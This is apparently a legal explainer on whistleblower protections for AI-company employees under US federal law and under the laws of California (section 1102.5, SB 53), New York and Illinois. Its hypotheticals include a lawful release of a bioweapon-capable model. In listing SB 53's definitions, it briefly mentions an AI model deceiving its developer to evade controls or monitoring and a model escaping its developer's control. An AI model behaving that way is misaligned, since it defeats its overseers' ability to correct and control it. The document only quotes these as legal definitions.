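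Causation is harder to prove under this act than under the contractor laws. Several federal appeals courts require the worker to show that the company would not have fired them "but for" the report, so an engineer who also had a poor performance review could lose. Courts also disagree about whether the act protects former employees from retaliation, such as a hostile reference, which can do lasting damage in a field this small.

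The act covers false claims for payment, so it doesn't help when the government gets exactly the dangerous product it ordered.

### Section 11(c) protects safety at work

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives some protection to almost every private-sector employee in the country. According to OSHA's *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, it also covers former employees and job applicants, and it protects people who file a safety complaint, raise concerns with management or ask to see the rules. But the act concerns the safety of workers, which limits how much it helps AI staff. It protects a technician who reports dangerous wiring in a data center, or a biologist who complains that a company's laboratory lacks proper ventilation. Someone who warns that a released model could help kill members of the public has probably not reported an occupational hazard.

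The section 11(c) procedure is weak even for the workers it covers. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2021) lists a 30-day filing deadline and a but-for standard of proof. OSHA can't order a company to take the worker back while the case continues. Federal courts have held that workers can't sue under section 11(c) themselves, so if OSHA finds in the worker's favor and the company won't settle, the Labor Department has to sue. Sarbanes-Oxley lets workers move a slow case to court, but section 11(c) doesn't. A worker OSHA turns down can ask it to review the decision, but has no further appeal under this law.

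An employee who spends a month after being fired looking for a lawyer may miss the deadline to file with OSHA. Someone who reported both a workplace hazard and a danger to the public would have good reason to file with OSHA immediately over the first report and use the contractor law for the second.

### Retaliation can be a federal crime

Congress made some retaliation a crime in the same 2002 act that protects employees of listed companies. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who intentionally retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about an actual or possible federal crime faces up to ten years in prison. The statute explicitly covers interference with someone's job or livelihood.

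In some ways this is the broadest protection in federal law. It applies to every industry and every federal crime, and it covers retaliation by people other than employers, so it could apply to an investor who blacklists a researcher or a developer that punishes an outside evaluator. An AI company might commit an ordinary federal crime such as wire fraud or lying to federal officials. For example, if a developer deceived government testers about what its model could do and an employee told the FBI, a manager who fired the employee in retaliation could go to prison.

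The conditions are strict, though. The officer must normally be federal, so a report to a state agency or a manager doesn't count. The information must be truthful, and the statute does not mention reasonable belief. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent to retaliate beyond a reasonable doubt, far more than a worker has to prove in a civil case.

The biggest limit is that only prosecutors can bring charges under Section 1513(e), and they rarely have. A fired worker can't sue under it. Some have instead tried the federal racketeering law, which lets victims of certain crimes sue for triple damages. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court let a former corporate tax employee pursue such a claim after he reported alleged tax fraud and lost his job. But a plaintiff must prove a pattern of related crimes. Section 1513(e) is probably more useful as a warning in a lawyer's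 letter than as a way to get a job back.

### Complaining together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers even if they have no union. Section 7 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and their employer may not punish them for it. The Act protects two engineers who jointly complain about pay, hours or safety at work. It may also protect one engineer who speaks for several others or tries to get them to act.

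The act protects employees only when the subject they raise relates to their interests as employees. The *Right to Warn* letter objected to agreements that let a company take back equity from departing critics, which is the kind of complaint about terms of employment that the act is meant to protect. The letter also warned about human extinction, but that warning was about the companies' product.

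The 1953 Supreme Court case *Jefferson Standard* shows how risky it can be for employees to criticize their employer's product. During a contract dispute in 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs but did not mention the dispute. The station fired them, and the Court upheld the firings because the leaflets were disloyal and had no visible connection to the technicians' working conditions. AI researchers who publicly call their employer's model unsafe could face the same argument. They would have a stronger case if they explained how the problem affected them at work, for example by saying that managers punish staff who report failed tests.

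The act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors. It defines a supervisor broadly, as anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, fire, promote, discipline or assign work to other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. A research scientist with no direct reports is usually covered, however senior or well paid, but the head of a safety team probably isn't. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy, even if they supervise nobody. As a result, the people most likely to see the full results of a company's tests, and to attend the meetings where it decides to release a model, often lack this protection.

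Workers have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which decides whether to pursue it. They can't sue the company under the act. The board can order reinstatement and lost pay. It has also used section 7 against restrictive contracts. Encode cites the board's ruling that a Michigan hospital broke the law by offering departing staff severance agreements with broad bans on criticism.

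### A few laws for particular products and crimes

Four narrower statutes could apply to an AI company, depending on what it sells or what it has done. The antitrust law protects employees who report criminal conduct such as price fixing, which might include a secret agreement among developers to hold down researchers' pay. The money-laundering law also covers violations of Treasury Department sanctions, so it could protect an employee who reports that the company is taking payments from a sanctioned customer.

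The consumer-finance law applies to companies that provide financial products or services to consumers, and to some of their suppliers. It might protect an engineer who reports that an AI loan adviser illegally misstates interest rates. The consumer-product law could protect an employee who reports that the battery in an AI toy or household robot breaks federal safety rules. It's much less clear whether that law would cover reports about a chatbot that isn't part of a physical product.

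All four statutes depend on a suspected violation of law, so they don't protect an employee who reports a danger that is legal. A complaint under any of them starts at the Labor Department.

### How the federal laws compare

The deadlines below are for a worker's first formal step after retaliation. One report can qualify for protection under several laws, so missing the deadline under one doesn't necessarily end a claim under another.

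| Statute | What may be reported | Channel | Deadline | Likely use at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor laws (41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701) | Waste, abuse or violations tied to federal contracts or grants; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, courts, contract officials, or company staff who handle misconduct | 3 years | A dangerous model at a developer that sells to the government |
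| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | No fixed list; managers and the government both count | 3 years | Billing an agency for a model that failed required tests |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud or violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, or a supervisor or investigator at the company | 180 days | False statements to investors by a listed developer |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Securities violations | The SEC, before the retaliation | Usually 6 years | False statements to investors, including by a private developer |
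| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Hazards to workers | OSHA or management | 30 days | Unsafe conditions in a data center or laboratory |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Truthful information about a federal crime | Federal law enforcement | None for the worker, who cannot bring the case | Lying to federal officials about a model |
| National Labor Relations Act | Working conditions, raised jointly | Coworkers, management, the labor board and often the public | 6 months | Joint objections to exit agreements |
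| Antitrust law | Criminal violations such as price fixing | The federal government or a supervisor | 180 days | Secret agreements among developers on pay or prices |
| Money-laundering law | Money laundering or sanctions violations | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | 90 days | Payments from a sanctioned customer |
| Consumer-finance law | Violations of consumer-finance rules | The employer or a government agency | 180 days | An AI adviser that misstates loan terms |
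| Consumer-product law | Violations of product-safety rules | The employer, the federal government or a state attorney general | 180 days | An unsafe AI toy or household robot |

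## What does general state law protect?

An engineer at a private AI developer with no federal contracts may have no protection under these federal laws, which leaves state law as the main protection. The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies, because most people who work on frontier models are in California. The section covers employees of private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones, and it protects reports of violations of almost any law. It doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, though New York and Illinois protect some of those reports.

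### Who can use section 1102.5

California's law covers employees of private and public employers, according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for staff at a California university. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) also applies to some businesses that get their workers from a labor contractor, so an evaluator supplied by a staffing agency may have a claim against the AI company. The section does not mention independent contractors.

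The section bars an employer from punishing someone because it believes they made a report or might make one, which would help a researcher whose company wrongly suspects her of writing to the attorney general. It also bars punishing someone for refusing to take part in an illegal activity, for a report made at a previous job, or for a family member's report. The section applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety evaluator who reported a failed test was only doing her ordinary work.

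The report can go to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a coworker with authority to investigate or fix the problem. An employee can also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. This list is broader than the one in the federal contractor laws, but it does not include journalists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation should qualify because it is a government agency, even if it has nothing to do with the company's contracts.

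California law can protect an employee who reports a problem to someone who already knows about it. In a case on SCOCAL, an online collection of California Supreme Court opinions, a nightclub worker lost her job after complaining to the owner about unpaid wages. An appeals court ruled against the state's claim on her behalf because it did not consider telling the owner something he already knew to be a disclosure. The state Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2023. The head of safety at an AI company has often seen a bad test result before anyone complains about it, so the ruling removes what could have been a common defense.

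Section 1102.5 also forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from making these reports. A handbook that told staff to get the legal department's approval before contacting a regulator about a crime would probably break the law. However, the section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating trade secret confidentiality, and a developer may well argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets.

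### The employee must suspect a violation

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. An engineer could report that the company is breaking export rules or mishandling customers' data, and she would still be protected if she were reasonably mistaken.

Because the section covers nearly every law, it may protect more AI whistleblowers than commentators assume. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee in their cyberattack example, whose company publicly misstated its test results, would have any legal recourse. That seems too pessimistic for an employee in California. Federal and state consumer laws forbid companies to deceive their customers, and an employee who knows that a public safety claim is false has a reasonable argument that the company is breaking these laws.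 She would be wise to explain in her report why she thinks the claim is illegal.

But if the company tells the truth about a dangerous model, or says nothing and has no duty to speak, she may have no violation to report.

### Proving retaliation in California

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code uses the same two-step test as Sarbanes-Oxley. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them, and the employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. The legislature added this test in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but some courts kept using an older test that was harder on workers.

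Wallen Lawson's case against PPG resolved the question. Lawson stocked and promoted PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers hadn't ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson, who was missing sales targets and was already on a performance plan. PPG fired Lawson some months later.

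A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson couldn't show that his poor performance was a pretext for firing him. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that this was the wrong test. A worker can meet the first step even when legitimate reasons also contributed to the firing. A safety researcher with a mediocre performance review therefore still has a case, although the review will help the company at the second step.

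Since January 2024, the California Labor Code's *Section 98.6* (2024) has created a presumption in the employee's favor when an employer retaliates within 90 days of certain protected acts. It covers whistleblowers by cross-referencing the chapter that contains section 1102.5, and the law firm LCW also reads it as covering some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. Neither section specifies how the presumption combines with the two-step test, so a fired employee has good reason to bring claims under both.

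According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill that created the presumption, the worker need only show that the employer knew of the protected act and punished the worker within 90 days of it. The employer can respond with evidence of a genuine reason. In the committee's example, an employer can still fire a worker it catches stealing the day after the worker complains. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts already considered timing, and that punishment within 90 days sometimes proves little, for instance when the worker got a raise between the complaint and the punishment. That's a fair point about the evidence, but the employer has the records of the raise and can easily produce them.

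A worker can sue for damages or complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Complaints are normally due within one year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Complaining is cheaper than suing, but the commissioner's office dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims of all kinds, according to a state report cited by the bill's author.

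The employer can owe a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the penalty now goes to the worker instead of the state. That amount would be trivial for a frontier developer. Lost pay and the worker's legal fees could cost it far more, especially if the pay included shares.

### A new safety law creates new violations to report

Section 1102.5 doesn't list the laws it covers, so its protection expands whenever a legislature passes a new one. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test it had promised in its safety policy might not have broken any law. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping the test can violate a state statute. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports it, even though the legislature never amended that section to mention AI.

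This protection matters most for employees outside the safety teams, because SB 53's own whistleblower provisions mainly cover staff who work on serious risks. The section containing those provisions, California Labor Code *§ 1107.1* (2025), expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. A product manager who learns that the company has misled the state about a model can therefore report it.

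New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models. A New York engineer who learns that the company missed the 72-hour deadline will likewise be able to report the violation under that state's general whistleblower law. It's less clear whether a California engineer could use section 1102.5 to report the same breach, because the section refers to "state" statutes without specifying which state's. A breach of the European Union's AI Act would not be enough by itself.

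The new protection covers employees only when they report a breach of the new duties. If a safety law requires a developer to publish its plans and report incidents, and the developer does both, an employee who thinks the model is too dangerous to release still has no violation to report. For this reason Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, advised that another law protecting AI staff who report violations would likely be redundant unless it added something, such as protection for reports of danger.

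### New York and Illinois protect reports of danger

Commentators disagree about how much state law already protects employees who report dangers that are not violations of law. Ben Gantt wrote in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that existing statutes and court-made law "generally only cover employees who report violations of law." The Institute for Law & AI called Illinois a model because its statute also covers dangers. The current Illinois and New York statutes both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without requiring a violation.

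Some of the confusion probably comes from summaries written before the laws changed. *Starikov v. CEVA Freight, LLC* reproduces New York's earlier wording, which protected a report only if the employer had broken a law and the violation created a danger. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* dates the current version to January 26, 2022. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect on January 1, 2025, extended a statute that had covered only violations to cover dangers too.

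Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors, so it offers freelancers who test models broader protection than California's law does. Anyone covered can report the conduct to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including a police department or the staff of a member of Congress. They can also object to the conduct or refuse to take part in it.

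The main drawback of New York's law is that, before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. There are exceptions, including when the danger to the public is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to a cover-up or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. An evaluator who sends alarming results straight to the state attorney general without checking whether an exception applies could lose the statute's protection for that report.

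Illinois has no such rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* protects disclosures to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. It requires a "good faith belief", while New York requires a reasonable one. The Illinois standard appears easier to meet, since it might protect a sincere employee even if colleagues would think the fear exaggerated.

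In New York, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for reasons other than the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* requires those grounds to be the sole reason, so a company that fired someone partly over a report should lose. A New York worker has two years to sue and can win punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. In Illinois, a court must award a successful worker a $10,000 penalty on top of lost pay, and the state attorney general can also bring a case.

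Neither statute defines a "substantial and specific danger". In a decision published on Leagle, a New York court held that an employer's failure to check whether job applicants could legally work in the country did not create one. A dangerous AI model is much more likely to qualify, but an employee should still describe who could get hurt and how.

### Firing that violates public policy

Judges in most states have also created a right to sue over a firing that violates a clearly established public policy. A worker who wins can often recover damages for emotional distress as well as lost pay. But the right usually covers only firing, so it may not help a researcher whose manager moves her to a worse job. It's also hard to predict whether a court will accept the claim.

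California courts allow a claim for wrongful firing in violation of public policy only if the policy has a basis in a constitution or statute, benefits the public, was well established at the time of the firing, and is fundamental. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts said his employer fired him for complaining that it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations because they carried out a policy that Congress had put in a statute. An AI evaluator could make a very similar complaint, but there is no comparable body of federal safety regulations for AI models.

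In Illinois, the outcome of a claim can depend on how the court describes the public policy at stake. In *Palmateer v. International Harvester* (1981), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who lost his job after telling the police that a coworker might be a thief. In *Turner v. Memorial Medical Center* (2009), it rejected a claim by a respiratory therapist who had told an accreditation inspector about a discrepancy in how the hospital's staff kept patient records, because it thought "patient safety" was too general to count as a clear public policy. A court could easily find "AI safety" too general as well, but it might accept a policy against helping people make biological weapons.

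New York's highest court refused to create a wrongful-discharge claim for at-will employees in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983) and left the question to the legislature. A New York employee therefore has to rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

### One dangerous release in three states

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can effectively help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. It has described the tests accurately, followed its published safety framework and met every reporting duty, and no rule forbids the release. Three evaluators worked on the tests, one each in San Francisco, New York City and Chicago. Each tells a manager that people may die, and the manager replies that the leadership has seen the results and made its decision. Each then writes to their state's attorney general, and the company fires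 all three. They may have different rights because the state where an employee works usually determines which employment law applies.

The San Francisco evaluator has no claim under section 1102.5, because she knows of no violation. SB 53 may protect her, since assessing such risks is her job, but a colleague from the sales team who sent the same letter probably couldn't rely on it. She could also argue that firing her violated the public policy behind the laws against biological weapons. The company would answer that those laws punish people who make or knowingly help with weapons, and that it did neither. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

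The New York evaluator has a good claim under section 740. He told his manager first, and the manager's reply shows that the company knew about the danger and wasn't going to fix it. The company's best argument is that the danger isn't "specific", because nobody has yet used the model to make a weapon and harm would occur only if someone committed a crime. He can reply that the tests identify a particular model and the particular help it gives.

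The Chicago evaluator's case is even simpler, because she didn't have to tell her manager before writing to the attorney general and needs only a good-faith belief in the danger.

Small changes to the facts would change these answers. The table covers only the three general statutes and assumes that a court accepts the danger as substantial and specific.

| What the evaluator does | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
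|---|---|---|---|
| Warns a manager about the legal release | No protection | Protection | Protection |
| Warns a state agency without telling a manager | No protection | Protection only if an exception applies | Protection |
| Refuses to help with the legal release | No protection | Protection | No protection |
| Gives the results to a newspaper | No protection | No protection | Probably no protection |
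| Tells a manager that the company lied in a report required by state law | Protection | Protection | Protection |

The Illinois act protects employees who report a danger but, oddly, protects refusals only when the employee believes that taking part would break the law. An Illinois engineer who thinks a lawful model release is too dangerous should therefore put the warning in writing before refusing to work on it.

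## What do the new state AI laws add?

The new state AI laws protect some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, and require the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. California's SB 53 has done both since January 2026. A weaker Connecticut law took effect in October, and Illinois's SB 315 will follow on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day but has no whistleblower provision. SB 53 matters most because it fills part of the gap that section 1102.5 leaves in California.

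### Who counts as a covered employee in California?

The whistleblower rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bind every "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

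In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably out of date. xAI has almost certainly become a large developer since SpaceX bought it, because SpaceX's revenue now counts toward xAI's. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so employees of a smaller lab may not know whether SB 53 applies to them.

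Even at a frontier developer, only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting a legal danger. The law defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorization, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
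- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The definition depends on a person's responsibilities rather than their job title. LawAI thinks a court could read it broadly, to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or narrowly, to cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

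The text of SB 53 supports a fairly broad reading of the definition. The law requires courts to construe it liberally. Its whistleblower chapter also covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, while the chapter on incident reports requires death or bodily injury. This difference helps security engineers, because a theft of weights is much more likely to cost money than to injure someone directly. The answers below apply the definition to typical jobs and are not based on any court ruling.

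| Role | Covered employee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tests whether models can help with weapons | Yes | Assesses the risk directly |
| Manager who decides whether safeguards are good enough for release | Yes | Manages the risk |
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Probably | Theft of weights can be a critical safety incident |
| Policy employee who writes the company's safety framework | Uncertain | May "manage" the risk, or only describe how others do |
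| Researcher who trains models and has no safety duties | Probably not | May notice a danger but isn't responsible for it |
| Salesperson or recruiter | No | Has no responsibility for these risks |
| Outside contractor or employee of an evaluation firm | Probably not | Isn't the developer's employee |
| Board member with no job at the company | No | Isn't an employee |

LawAI notes that a contractor who works full-time for one developer for a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

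Developers must notify covered employees of their rights in one of two ways. They can post a notice in every workplace, give new hires an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Or they can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. A personal notice is useful evidence that the company considered the recipient covered. An employee who never got one may still be covered, since the company may have read the definition too narrowly.

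### Which dangers count?

A covered employee can report either a violation of SB 53's safety rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things:

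- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some very serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build and use conventional explosives. Conventional explosives aren't on the list, so an employee who reports this danger has no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken the law's safety rules. The same is true of a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals' computers if the criminals oversee each step of the attack. A model that causes hundreds of deaths one at a time, in unrelated incidents, may not qualify either.

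The law also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in a similar form, and risks from lawful federal government activities. An employee who thinks a military use of the company's model could kill bystanders may therefore have to rely on the federal contractor laws.

The San Francisco evaluator in the previous section, whose company lawfully released a model that helps people make biological weapons, has a strong claim. Her job is to test for this risk, biological weapons are on the list, and an attack could easily hurt more than 50 people. The company might argue that the model's help wasn't "expert-level" or that the same information is online, so it would help if her report explained how much the model adds to what a person could find without it.

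An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the danger, not proof that 50 people will die. LawAI still worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the damage from a new kind of risk is very hard to estimate. New York's general whistleblower law has no minimum number of victims.

### Who can receive the report?

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't include journalists among these recipients. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

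LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Someone who wants to brief a senator about a legal danger would be safer writing to a federal agency or the attorney general first.

The state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects companies' incident reports, is also missing from the list. An employee can report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, but not a danger that breaks no law. Within the company, a warning about such a danger to a colleague who isn't the employee's superior is protected only if the colleague is also a covered employee, so a warning to a human resources officer might not be protected.

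### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and violations to the company anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing doesn't go to that person.

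The quarterly rule may be the most valuable part, because a chief executive who wants to release a model can ignore an evaluator's email more easily than a concern the whole board has seen. The board can still decide to do nothing, though, and if the release is only a week away, the board may not see the concern until after the model is out.

Anonymity may be weak in practice. If only six people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it, and LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. The law also doesn't specify who must run the channel, so the company's own lawyers could do it, although their duty is to the company.

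Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI explains that someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them.

### What can a covered employee win?

An employee who sues under SB 53 benefits from the contributing-factor test, and a court can award the employee legal fees if they win.

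The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, which might require the company to give them their job back. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. Early relief matters in AI because a case can last years, and the model in question may be obsolete by the time it ends.

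California already offered similar remedies to employees who reported violations, so SB 53 mainly extends them to people who report dangers. The law doesn't list the damages a court can award or set a deadline for suing. A fired employee would be sensible to file any complaint or lawsuit within the Labor Commissioner's usual one-year limit.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its safety framework, makes false statements about it or fails to report an incident. Retaliation still carries only the general $10,000 penalty.

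### What happens to the reports?

The attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to investigate. According to LawAI, the attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. SB 53 might therefore fully protect an employee without anyone acting on their report.

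Starting on January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals from covered employees' reports. Until then, the state doesn't have to publish any figures on how often employees have used the law. The employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This exemption protects the employees who file them but makes it hard for outsiders to check how the state handled the reports.

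The first total will be hard to interpret. It doesn't have to include reports from employees outside the definition, such as a salesperson who uses section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53. A low number could mean that developers are behaving well, or that staff don't know about the law or don't trust it.

### Is the protection an illusion?

In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, argued that SB 53 creates "a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". It said the law excludes most people who work on AI and generally protects the rest only after someone has been hurt.

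The objection about who is covered is largely right. The law doesn't cover freelancers or board members, and it probably doesn't cover most engineers. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads, by contrast, protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower scope. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects only reports inside the company and to government, so a training engineer covered by the law could write to the attorney general but would not be protected for publishing anything. Gandhi's argument would be stronger against a law that protected leaks to the press.

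A covered employee may report a "danger", which exists before anyone is hurt. The Public Press wrote that three of the four reportable problems require injury or death to have happened already, but it was describing critical safety incidents, which the law uses to determine who is covered, not what they may report. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, correctly told the Public Press that the law protects reports made "before or after" harm.

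The law requires whistleblowers to have reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, therefore overstated the problem when she told the Public Press that they would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Still, the threshold might feel that way to an engineer deciding whether to write to the attorney general.

SB 53 adds to section 1102.5 without replacing any of it, which is the best reply to the Public Press. LawAI thinks the law's major success is increasing the number of violations that employees can report. Any employee can now report that a developer misled the public about catastrophic risks, failed to report a critical safety incident, left required information out of its report on a new model, or didn't follow its own safety framework.

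The last of these can sometimes turn an otherwise lawful danger into a violation. Suppose a large developer's framework promises not to release a model that helps with biological weapons until a particular safeguard works, but the safeguard fails and the company releases the model anyway. A salesperson who learns of this can report the broken promise under section 1102.5, even though SB 53 wouldn't have protected her for reporting the danger itself.

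If the framework had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", she would probably have nothing to report. Employees outside the safety teams therefore get more protection at companies that make specific promises, and companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 gives safety evaluators a right they didn't have before, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole. But the word is fair for a freelance tester in California, or for an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a danger that the company has neither lied about nor promised to prevent, because SB 53 doesn't protect them for reporting it. Luskin (2025) criticized the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed its secure channel and its requirement that companies post employees' rights.

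### Illinois copied SB 53, with some odd results

The whistleblower section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is nearly identical to California's. It has the same definition of a covered employee, thresholds for catastrophic risk and rules on notices, but adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of whistleblower reports.

The Illinois law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly describes the Illinois channel as going beyond California's approach.

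The Illinois law leaves out California's remedies. It doesn't mention legal fees, temporary orders or the standard of proof, and it states that it creates no private right to sue. It also sets no fines for retaliation. A fired evaluator would have to sue under the state's older, general Whistleblower Act. That act is better for most Illinois employees, since it lets them sue and covers dangers that break no law, with no minimum number of deaths.

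SB 315 also adds a sentence to that older law. The sentence forbids employers to retaliate against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. Unlike the older law's main provisions, it doesn't specify who may receive a report. An employee who told a newspaper that a developer had hidden a safety incident could therefore argue that the sentence protects them. Relying on that argument would be risky, since a court might infer the usual limits on who may receive a report. The sentence also mentions only a violation, not a belief that one has occurred, so an employee who turned out to be wrong might lose. Reporting to a government agency avoids both problems.

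The Illinois law's confidentiality rule may also contain a mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but whistleblowers are covered in Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with reports. Someone could use the error to argue that an employee's report is a public record. Other exemptions might still apply, but an employee worried about exposure may want to leave out identifying details that the agency doesn't need.

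The Illinois law doesn't require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028, so there will be no violations of that requirement for employees to report before then. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours starts in 2027.

### New York relies on its general law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports, fines and developers' disclosure statements, but none on employees who report problems. It preserves rights under existing law, so section 740 of the New York Labor Law still applies, including its protection for contractors and for reports of dangers that break no law.

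Law firms' summaries of New York's whistleblower protections can mislead. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", which is true of the RAISE Act but not of the state. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the removal of employee protections among the 2026 amendment's changes, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already had none. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier amendment removed the whistleblower protections in the original bill. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

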